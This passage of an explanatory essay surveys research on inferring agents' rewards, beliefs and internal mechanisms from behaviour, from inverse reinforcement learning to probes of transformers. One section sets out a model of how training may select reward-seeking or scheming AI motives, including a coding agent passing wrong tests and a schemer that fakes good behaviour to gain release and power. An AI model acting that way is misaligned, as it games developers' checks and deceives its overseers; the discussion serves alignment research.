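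Other ambiguities are harder to spot. Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall and has to reach an office, either directly or through a kitchen. It discounts rewards by a factor γ of 0.9 per step, so a reward one step later counts 90 percent as much. Here are two reward functions for its three possible moves.

| Move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to office | 5 | 5 |
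| Hall to kitchen | 2 | 92 |
| Kitchen to office | 4 | −96 |
| Total for the kitchen route | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 | 92 − 0.9 × 96 = 5.6 |

Under both functions the kitchen route is worth 5.6 and the direct route 5, so the robot should go through the kitchen. The second function suggests that the robot strongly prefers arriving in the kitchen and strongly dislikes leaving, but its behaviour shows neither preference.

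The second function comes from the first by *potential shaping*. Give each place *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The kitchen has a potential of 100, and the hall and office have 0. The robot gains an extra 90 when it enters the kitchen and loses 100 when it leaves. After discounting, that loss is worth 90, so the two changes cancel.

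Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. As with the bidders in the auction, varying the conditions can help. Suppose somebody locks the door between the kitchen and the office, so a trip to the kitchen ends there. The first function now gives 2 for the kitchen and 5 for the office, while the second gives 92 and 5, so one trip would show which function fits.

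### Which ambiguities matter

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to our question. If the building never changes and we only want to know the robot's best route, we don't need to choose between the two columns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ambiguities are harmless for many kinds of data and many uses. They found that most kinds of data are enough to calculate the best behaviour in the environment the data came from.

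A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about her preferences than one who never does, if close comparisons produce more mistakes in a known way. Suppose a person compares outcomes in pairs without error, and prefers A to B and B to C. From this we can learn only the order, not whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. Now suppose she sometimes makes mistakes. In the usual model, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one outcome over another equals the difference in their value. If she chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 88 percent of the time, A is worth about 1 more than B, and B about 2 more than C. The gamble is then worth about 1.5 more than C on average, so she should prefer B. This inference depends entirely on the model of her mistakes being right.

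Ambiguities that were harmless in one environment can matter in another. For example, a robot might take a lift that is equally likely to stop at either of two floors. Rewards of 4 and 6 for the two floors fit its behaviour exactly as well as rewards of 0 and 10, because both average 5. Then a repair makes the lift stop at the first floor nine times in ten. The averages become 4.2 and 1, so if the stairs are worth 3, the lift is better under the first reward function and the stairs are better under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, the old data may put no limit on which behaviour is best under the learned reward. The result requires that the reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does with the lift. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who learns a reward in a simulation and uses it in the world.

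### The planner and the reward

So far the robot has been good at achieving its goals. People often aren't, and their goals are more ambiguous to an observer who doesn't know how good they are at achieving them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two hidden things, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

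An agent that goes left at every junction may want to go left and plan well. It may want to go right but plan perversely, always choosing the action that serves its goal worst. Or it may want nothing and go left whatever its reward function is. These three combinations of goal and planning method predict the same behaviour at every possible junction, so observing more junctions won't tell them apart, though it could tell the robot's two reward functions apart.

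For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use this and an earlier theorem to conclude that, whatever a machine does on behalf of a person whose rationality is unknown, it does at least half as badly as it possibly could according to some reward function that fits everything the person has done.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. To see whether this works here, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to calculate the behaviour, so a pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three useless pairs are hardly more complicated than the behaviour:

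- a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does;
- a planner that picks the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent actually does.

The pair we would call a fair description of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of each such effect. Under a standard simplicity prior, every extra bit of program halves the probability, so a description only 20 bits longer than a useless one starts out about a million times less probable.

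Even if the fair description were the shortest, another description only slightly longer would fit the same behaviour. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, so the two reversals cancel. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

The result about opposites is the more secure of the two. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the fair description is longer than the useless ones, and they support this mainly by pointing to the complexity of human bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. Both results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the fair description takes a single symbol.

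### What could break the tie

An observer who assumes some rationality can nearly rule out the perverse planner. Suppose one agent in a thousand plans perversely, the rest plan well, and left and right are equally common goals. Then there is a 99.9 percent probability that an agent that always goes left wants to go left. That figure comes entirely from the assumption about rationality, because a good planner that wants to go left and a perverse planner that wants to go right would behave identically.

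Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such assumptions normative and argue only that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. But simple versions of these assumptions are wrong about people. A common one treats people as *noisily rational*, which means they usually choose what is best for them and make random mistakes. Suppose a man who wants to lose weight orders dessert ten times in a row, and the model assumes a 12 percent chance of a mistake each time. The probability of ten orders is about 6 in 10 billion if he wants to avoid dessert, and 28 percent if he wants it. Under the model, it is then almost certain that he really wants dessert, though he may just have a bad habit.

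Some philosophers would say that the perverse agent was never a real rival. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman the interpretationist view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. On this view, rationality is part of what it means to have a goal, so an agent that will never go right, nor accept help in going right, doesn't want to go right in any sense that matters. This answers the junction case well. It helps less with the man and his dessert, because both accounts treat him as fairly rational and differ on what would be good for him.

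People can judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, presumably because their minds are alike. A machine could learn these assumptions from human judgements, for instance from examples people have labelled as mistakes. But the labels would vary. American and Indian observers have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a famous puzzle about gambles was rational, the respondents disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

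Other kinds of evidence could help, but each requires its own assumption. A man's statement that he regrets the dessert is also behaviour, and it counts against his wanting it only if people usually report their wishes accurately. An investigator who looks inside the agent may find separate parts that work like beliefs and preferences, but must still decide which is which, perhaps by assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. These assumptions are modest, and a few together might exclude the useless pairs.

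### Small errors about the planner

If we have to assume something about the planner, we need to know how accurate that assumption has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when the functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the functions are unrelated.

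An analyst can misjudge how often an agent makes mistakes and still rank its options correctly. Suppose an agent goes left 88 percent of the time and right the rest, and the analyst assumes that the log odds of going left equal β times the difference in value, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The log odds are about 2, so left is worth 2 more than right if β is 1, and 1 more if β is 2. An error in β changes only the scale of the difference, so the ranking stays correct.

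An error in the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose the delivery robot's real rewards are those in the first column, but its real discount factor is 0.91. The kitchen route is then worth 5.64 to it, so it takes that route. An analyst who thinks the factor is 0.9 could settle on the second column, which makes the kitchen route worth 5.6. With the true factor, however, the second column makes that route worth only 92 − 0.91 × 96 = 4.64, less than the 5 for going directly, so an error of 0.01 has led the analyst to rewards that favour the wrong route.

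Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen with any error in the discount factor, however small, for every standard model of the planner. The analyst can't guarantee a distance of less than 0.5, which is hardly better than picking a reward function at random. The same is true of any error about how the environment responds to actions.

Slightly wrong data can also reverse the inferred preference. With β at 1, an agent that values going left 0.01 more than going right goes left 50.25 percent of the time, while one with the opposite preference goes left 49.75 percent of the time. Considering only reward functions above a certain size doesn't exclude such faint preferences, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward function without strengthening the preference.

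These are worst cases, and an analyst could avoid some of them by ruling out implausible rewards. Few people would believe that a robot gains 92 for entering a kitchen and loses 96 for leaving. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions might make the inference reliable, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human planning caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models caused smaller ones. So improving the model of the planner is worthwhile in practice, even if an imperfect model can't guarantee an accurate result.

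### When training fits two goals

Training can reward a system equally for pursuing either of two goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was to reach the end.

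The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over gaps and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent kept its skills in the new setting but used them for something other than the intended goal. When they put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

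In another of their games, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking them up always helped. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. The agent resembles an animal whose surroundings have changed since selection shaped it.

Both experiments separate possible goals, as the locked door separates the robot's two reward functions, but neither leaves only one candidate. An agent that runs past the coin may be trying to reach the end of the level or may just have a habit of moving right, and in most levels both would produce the same behaviour. The researchers also had to think of the coin before they could test the agent by moving it. For a language model trained on thousands of kinds of task, nobody has a full list of the things that always went together in training.

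### Three motives behind the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety, have applied the same reasoning to much more capable systems. Their *behavioural selection model* treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens a pattern if the actions it causes earn reward. To predict which patterns will end up controlling the AI's behaviour, we can look for the ones that cause actions that lead to their own selection.

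Suppose a coding agent earns a point for each test its program passes, and 3 of every 100 tests are wrong. An agent that wants to write correct code, as the developers intend, will pass 97. An agent that will do whatever passes a test can pass all 100. Training therefore favours the second agent, provided it at some point writes incorrect code to pass a wrong test. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could lead an AI to earn the highest possible reward.

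| Motive | Why it earns the most reward | If developers openly offer reward for something harmful | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward is the goal | Accepts | Probably continues to do what training would reward |
| Scheming | High reward leads to release, which helps with some long-term goal | Refuses if accepting would give it away | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of narrow motives | Each motive pays off in some part of training | Depends on the motives involved | Ranges from harmless habits to seeking power |

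If every motive produces the same behaviour in training, the Discrimination premise fails. The offer in the third column is one situation that could distinguish the motives, but a schemer that recognises the test can pass it. The same problem arises in audits for hidden objectives, which a later section covers.

The patchwork is also less definite than the other two. It can include a motive for each situation, and that motive can simply be to do whatever the AI does there. Any behaviour fits such a description, just as any behaviour fits Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. A patchwork makes no predictions until the person proposing it specifies which motives it contains.

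Much of the disagreement about the model concerns the prior. Current AIs do not earn the highest possible reward, partly because they never try some of the tricks that would increase it. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining, so an intended motive may survive even if it scores 97 rather than 100. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this and treat selection as one influence among several. A bias towards simplicity might favour a single general motive over a patchwork. A bias towards speed might count against scheming, because a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its real goal.

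The counting argument for scheming is that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to earn reward now and gain power later, so far more possible goals lead to scheming than to reward-seeking. Critics reply that this doesn't show scheming is more likely unless we know how likely training is to produce each goal. For example, if there were 1,000 scheming goals, each with a probability of one in a million, and a single reward-seeking goal with a probability of one in a hundred, reward-seeking would be ten times as probable as all the scheming goals together. These figures are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, which is a good reason not to put much trust in the count.

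Other critics doubt that the three categories are the most useful, since an AI in any of them could behave well or badly. They also note that developers now shape motives partly by training AIs on written descriptions of the character they want. Mallen replies that the model can include such training as another selection process, though that makes it more complicated.

The most serious omission is that a capable AI might reflect on its own goals and revise them, or pick up new ones from other AIs through shared memory. Mallen has since written that he should have made this clearer, and that reflection might be the main cause of an AI's motives. He still thinks the motive behind a behaviour matters. An AI that cheats on tests because it wants reward in general may look for new ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while one that cheats because of a few narrow habits probably won't.

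### Recovering a reward from a language model

In principle, inverse reinforcement learning could help tell such motives apart. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried it on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a reward function they had built. They then tried to recover that function from the model's outputs, and could check the result against the original.

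The method takes pairs of texts, a toxic one from before the training and a non-toxic one from after it. It looks for a reward function that scores the non-toxic text well above the toxic one, and it penalises a pair more heavily when the toxic text scores higher. The function is a weighted sum of the numbers that the original language model uses internally to represent a text.

The team tested the recovered functions on 500 sentences, half of them toxic. The function from the smaller model classified 84 percent correctly and the one from the larger model 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both did slightly better than the reward function the team had used in training.

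In that last result, the recovered reward function sorted sentences better than the original, so it differs from the original somewhere. The test measured agreement with people's toxicity labels, not how closely the two functions matched. Each pair also contained one toxic and one non-toxic text, so the method was given the distinction it was supposed to find. The method did not get everything from the pairs, though, because accuracy fell to 50 percent for a badly trained copy of the smaller model.

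The team also used the recovered functions to train new models. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before reward training | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original in both cases. The smaller model's result is stronger evidence, because the original reward barely changed the larger model, so there was little effect to reproduce.

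The experiment also ran into the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described. Of the 60 reward functions the method produced for the smaller model, eight sorted sentences about equally well but scored them differently, some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a user can choose the version that suits a task, but it is a weakness for anyone trying to identify the reward the model was actually trained on. The experiment therefore shows that outputs can reveal a goal's general direction when the investigator already suspects what it is. Joselowitz and colleagues did not attempt the much harder task of finding a goal that nobody suspects.

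### Fitting beliefs to answers

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. A doctor who orders a kidney test may think the patient is probably ill, or may think illness unlikely but want to be safe. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a language model's answers to many different questions about a case were consistent with a single belief.

They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions: one for a numerical probability, two for a rating or a range, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to order the test or accept a bet.

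They then gave each case a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, to represent the model's degree of belief. The probability of a "yes" to decision *j* is given by

log odds of yes = a_j + b_j × (log odds of z),

where a_j and b_j are the same for all cases. Suppose that *b* is 2 and *a* is 1.39 for ordering a kidney test. The model will order it 80 percent of the time when *z* is 0.5, half the time when *z* is one third, and 20 percent of the time when *z* is 0.2. One third is therefore its decision threshold. The formula is deliberately rigid, because a flexible enough formula could squeeze any behaviour out of one number.

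The researchers judged success by how well they could predict answers they had held back. They estimated *z* for new cases from the model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

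The predictions for the best models also stayed accurate in an area, or with a way of posing the decision, that was not used in the fitting. This is the strongest evidence in the study, since there would be no reason to expect a formula that merely summarised old answers to work there. For those models, predictions from the single question about probability were over 90 percent as good as predictions from all the other answers together.

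Wording affected weaker models more. The threshold is the same for acting when the probability is above one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet at two to one. But weaker models often needed a higher *z* to say yes when the question was about a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail, hardly differed between the versions and came closest to the threshold it was told to use.

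A reluctance to bet could come from a lower belief or from a dislike of risk, which is a milder form of the planner-and-reward problem. Smolin and Wilder separate the two by assuming that a model's stated probabilities equal its beliefs on average. If a model consistently understated its probabilities, the inferred beliefs would be too low, but the inferred thresholds would shift to match and the predictions would be just as good. The study therefore supports the claim that a capable model's answers are consistent with one another. Concluding that the inferred beliefs are what the model "really" believes requires either that assumption or the interpretationist view that having a belief just means that attributing it predicts behaviour well.

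A model's stated probability may also describe only the belief it reached in that conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a patient's case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations with the same model can therefore arrive at different beliefs about the same patient, so answers from one are a less reliable guide to decisions in the other.

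## Inferring internal mechanisms from behaviour

Knowing what an agent wants and believes doesn't tell us which computations produce its behaviour. A calculator that answers 56 to 7 × 8 may have added up eight sevens or looked the answer up in a table. But a calculator that correctly multiplies any two ten-digit numbers almost certainly doesn't look up each answer, because the table would need about 10²⁰ entries. Good performance on a demanding enough task can therefore tell us something about how a system works internally.

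### What a good predictor has to track

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), over and over. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. If she sees 0 and then 1, the machine must be about to print a random digit. If she sees 1 and then 0, it is equally likely to be about to print the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 in the second. If she remembered only the odds for the next digit, she would predict the one after it less accurately.

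*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this machine to introduce *belief states*. A belief state is the set of probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the machine's possible hidden positions. With three positions, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one position. Someone who knows how the machine works can calculate every point the reader could reach.

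The team did this for another process with three hidden states, which prints the letters A, B and C. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on only the strings to predict the next letter. For each string, they recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer. They used linear regression to look for a flat projection of those numbers that matched the calculated beliefs, and the resulting projection showed the fractal.

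A regression with 64 inputs can produce a shape that isn't really there, so the team ran several checks. When they fitted the projection to 20 percent of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The pattern also sharpened gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design.

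In a second process, the machine prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal reader can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) more closely than distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). This time no single layer contained the whole pattern, and the team found it only by combining all the layers.

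This is a forward inference from a task to a mechanism, like adaptive thinking in evolutionary psychology, and it led to a prediction that could easily have failed. It worked partly because the researchers had chosen the hidden process and kept it small, with at most five states and three symbols. Nobody can calculate the belief states for English. A transformer also doesn't need this internal layout to predict well, since somebody has built one by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the pattern to update its predictions.

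### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result, that anyone can recover a world model from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent without looking inside the agent. A world model here is an estimate of how probable each next state is, given any current state and action.

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to push a sticky door ten times, and each push has a 70 percent chance of opening it. The robot can choose as its goal either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. It has to announce its choice with its first move, say by turning left for the first goal and right for the second. These are its chances of success.

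| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches from right to left when *r* reaches 7. Someone who had never seen the door could infer from this that it opens between about 64 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole model.

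The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose we know only that it achieves any goal at least half as often as the best possible robot would. It could then turn either way when *r* is 6 or 7, but it would still have to turn right at 5 and left at 8. In general, if an agent falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ, on goals with up to *n* steps, the error in a recovered probability *p* is at most

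√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, with δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.068. Making this bound ten times smaller requires goals of about 10,000 steps.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and probabilities that never change, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the agent doesn't choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumptions about seeing the state and not choosing at random. If δ is 0.1, for example, a robot that chooses at random still has to turn right at least 78 percent of the time when *r* is 6, so repeated trials reveal its preference.

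The result does not hold for agents that optimize only for the next step. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, a robot trying to open it immediately will push, whether pushing works 70 or 90 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover these probabilities from such an agent, even one that always makes the best choice.

They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

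Inverse reinforcement learning recovers an agent's goal from its behaviour and its environment, whereas this method recovers the environment from the behaviour and the goal. This method has a big advantage because the investigator sets the goals. But "contain" has a weak meaning in the paper's title. The theorem shows that the agent's choices, taken together, determine the probabilities. A gigantic table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem without calculating anything. As with the calculator, the table's size is a good reason to doubt that a real agent works this way, but that argument is separate from the theorem. Richens and colleagues similarly say the proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

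### Good predictions without Newton

In the seventeenth century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also apply to much besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newton's laws.

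They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. They then finetuned the model to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit, supplying the correct force at 1 percent of the points. A model that already represented masses and distances should need few examples, because Newton's law is a simple function of them, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly.

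To find out what law the transformer was following, the team finetuned it on more solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. In the correct formula, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For one group of solar systems, the program found that the transformer's forces were roughly proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. It found a different formula for each of the five groups. The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses and positions, so the task was feasible.

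The researchers wanted a test that didn't depend on one quantity such as force, so they developed an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model generalises from very little data. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The team gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, finetuned a model on 100 labelled sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalises by board should predict the same label for sequences that end in the same position, and often different labels for sequences that don't. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to generalise by board.

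Part of the explanation seems to be that the models group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the team trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. This result and the finding by Shai and colleagues can both hold, even though two such boards can lead to different games and an ideal predictor would keep them apart, because the tests measure different things. A regression can find information that is present in a network's activity even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning a new task.

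In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the orbit model's failure was partly due to how its data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the model started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear prediction of a planet's position from the model's representation of these bins explained only 86 percent of the variation. A model can hardly calculate distances or forces without accurate positions.

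Liu's team therefore gave their transformer continuous coordinates and added a little noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. It predicted orbits well but still didn't represent forces precisely. Which quantities it represented depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear read-out could explain.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
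|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it is given a long history of positions, but it represents the force when it is given only two, which are all that Newton's laws require. The Keplerian version made more accurate predictions over long periods, so choosing the better predictor would have meant choosing the less precise representation of force.

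The reply makes the original failure look less general, but it supports the main conclusion that accurate prediction doesn't show which mechanism a model uses. The evidence for a Newtonian mechanism is weaker than 0.999 suggests. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and a read-out might recover the force from a network that never uses it. A better test would be to change the represented force and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

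### One picture, two networks

The two orbit models made slightly different predictions, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks whose outputs are practically identical for every possible input.

Each network draws a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its colour. One picture therefore shows everything the network can do. Any neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture that shows how strongly the neuron responds at each pixel.

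Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing among fifteen variants in each generation. One line of breeding had produced a skull. Kumar's team converted the skull network into an equivalent layered form, made a copy with random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their neurons respond differently. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear early and continue through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final layer.

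The team then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, some changes opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, but the image was still a skull. In the copy, the changes produced meaningless distortions. The team chose the published examples to show each network at its best, but also released the full set.

Kumar's team still found the difference when they tried other combinations of neurons and when they also changed the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the copy has the same tidy structure spread across groups of neurons, where looking at neurons one by one would miss it. A stronger objection is that the skull's tidy structure may be unusual. People bred the skull over many generations by picking variants they liked, which probably favoured networks that change in ways people find meaningful. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how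 common disorder is elsewhere.

The team suspects that large language models have the same kind of disorder, but some of its behavioural evidence is slight. One example consists of six answers from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, which are weak evidence about current models. GPT-3 added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three trials, and added three chickens, two ducks and four geese incorrectly in all three.

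Later work shows that gradient descent doesn't always produce disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained what was left. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and clearer, more symmetrical patterns appeared. To measure the improvement, they changed each weight slightly and used a vision model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same size by standard methods scored zero on this test. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

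In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. They added a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way drew nearly the same butterfly as a normally trained one, but its internal patterns were much more regular.

The same penalty affected how soon a transformer solved problems it had not seen. Without the penalty, a transformer learning modular division, in which whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, got at least 99 percent of its training problems right within 1,000 steps. It got almost none of the held-out problems right for tens of thousands of steps, and solved them at around step 79,000. The fastest version of the penalty typically cut the number of steps needed by a factor of about twelve. Because a transformer could score well on the training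 problems by memorising them, high scores on the held-out problems were much better evidence of a general method. The skull has no held-out inputs to try, so we can tell the two versions apart only by changing the weights, training the network further or looking inside it.

### Porcelain and computers

Different physical systems, or different procedures, can perform the same function. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*. Guest and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists forget it when they treat reverse engineering a mind as if it were reverse engineering a substance.

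Their example of a substance is porcelain. Chinese potters made it centuries before Europeans could. European governments sent spies to learn the method, while alchemists and manufacturers tried glass, soapstone and animal bones. Florence produced a soft version around 1575. The alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, and in 1794 Josiah Spode produced bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. Such a search succeeds when it finds ingredients and a method whose product has all the relevant properties of the original. The search is large because even twenty possible ingredients can be combined in about a million ways, not counting the different ways to fire them.

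Guest's team uses the IBM System/360, which engineers in the Soviet Union and its allies copied, as their example of a computer. A successful copy had to run the same programs but could use different components. A computer can therefore be copied perfectly, in the relevant sense, without the structural similarity that copying porcelain requires. The team objects when researchers call the brain a computer and then treat correlations between a brain and an artificial network as evidence that the two work alike, because they think that test suits a substance like porcelain rather than a computer.

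The distinction is useful, but porcelain is a less simple case than it seems. Bone china is white and translucent like Chinese porcelain but is made from a different recipe, so matching a substance's properties doesn't reveal how its original makers produced it. Structural similarity can still be evidence about computation. The fractal in the transformer was informative because few other mechanisms would be likely to produce it. A loose correlation between two systems that both respond to pictures is much less informative, because many mechanisms would produce one.

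In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel defend a version of the method that takes these differences into account. They use three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which steps it follows, and which physical parts carry out those steps. A researcher starts by working out the best solution to a task, adjusts it to fit what people do, and uses it to suggest hypotheses about the steps and the parts.

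In their example, people sort bars of different lengths into two equally common categories. Bars in category A average 10 centimetres, bars in category B average 12, and both have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. To make the fewest mistakes, a participant should answer A for bars shorter than 11 centimetres and B for longer ones. Suppose a participant switches at 11.5 centimetres instead. A bar of that length is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to come from B as from A. The participant may believe that A bars are 2.7 times as common as B bars, or that mistaking an A for a B is 2.7 times as bad as the reverse.

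Even a participant who switches at exactly 11 centimetres might be comparing each bar with a remembered length rather than calculating probabilities, because both procedures would produce the same answers. An experimenter could distinguish them by announcing that long bars will now be rarer and seeing whether the participant adjusts immediately or only after making mistakes.

Zednik and Jäkel accept that the method relies on unsystematic adjustments and rules of thumb, and that different researchers may use it to reach conflicting explanations. They defend it as a productive way to find testable hypotheses. This modest claim survives the objection from multiple realisability as long as somebody tests the hypotheses about steps and parts separately, since improving the fit to behaviour doesn't test them.

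### Does looking inside settle it?

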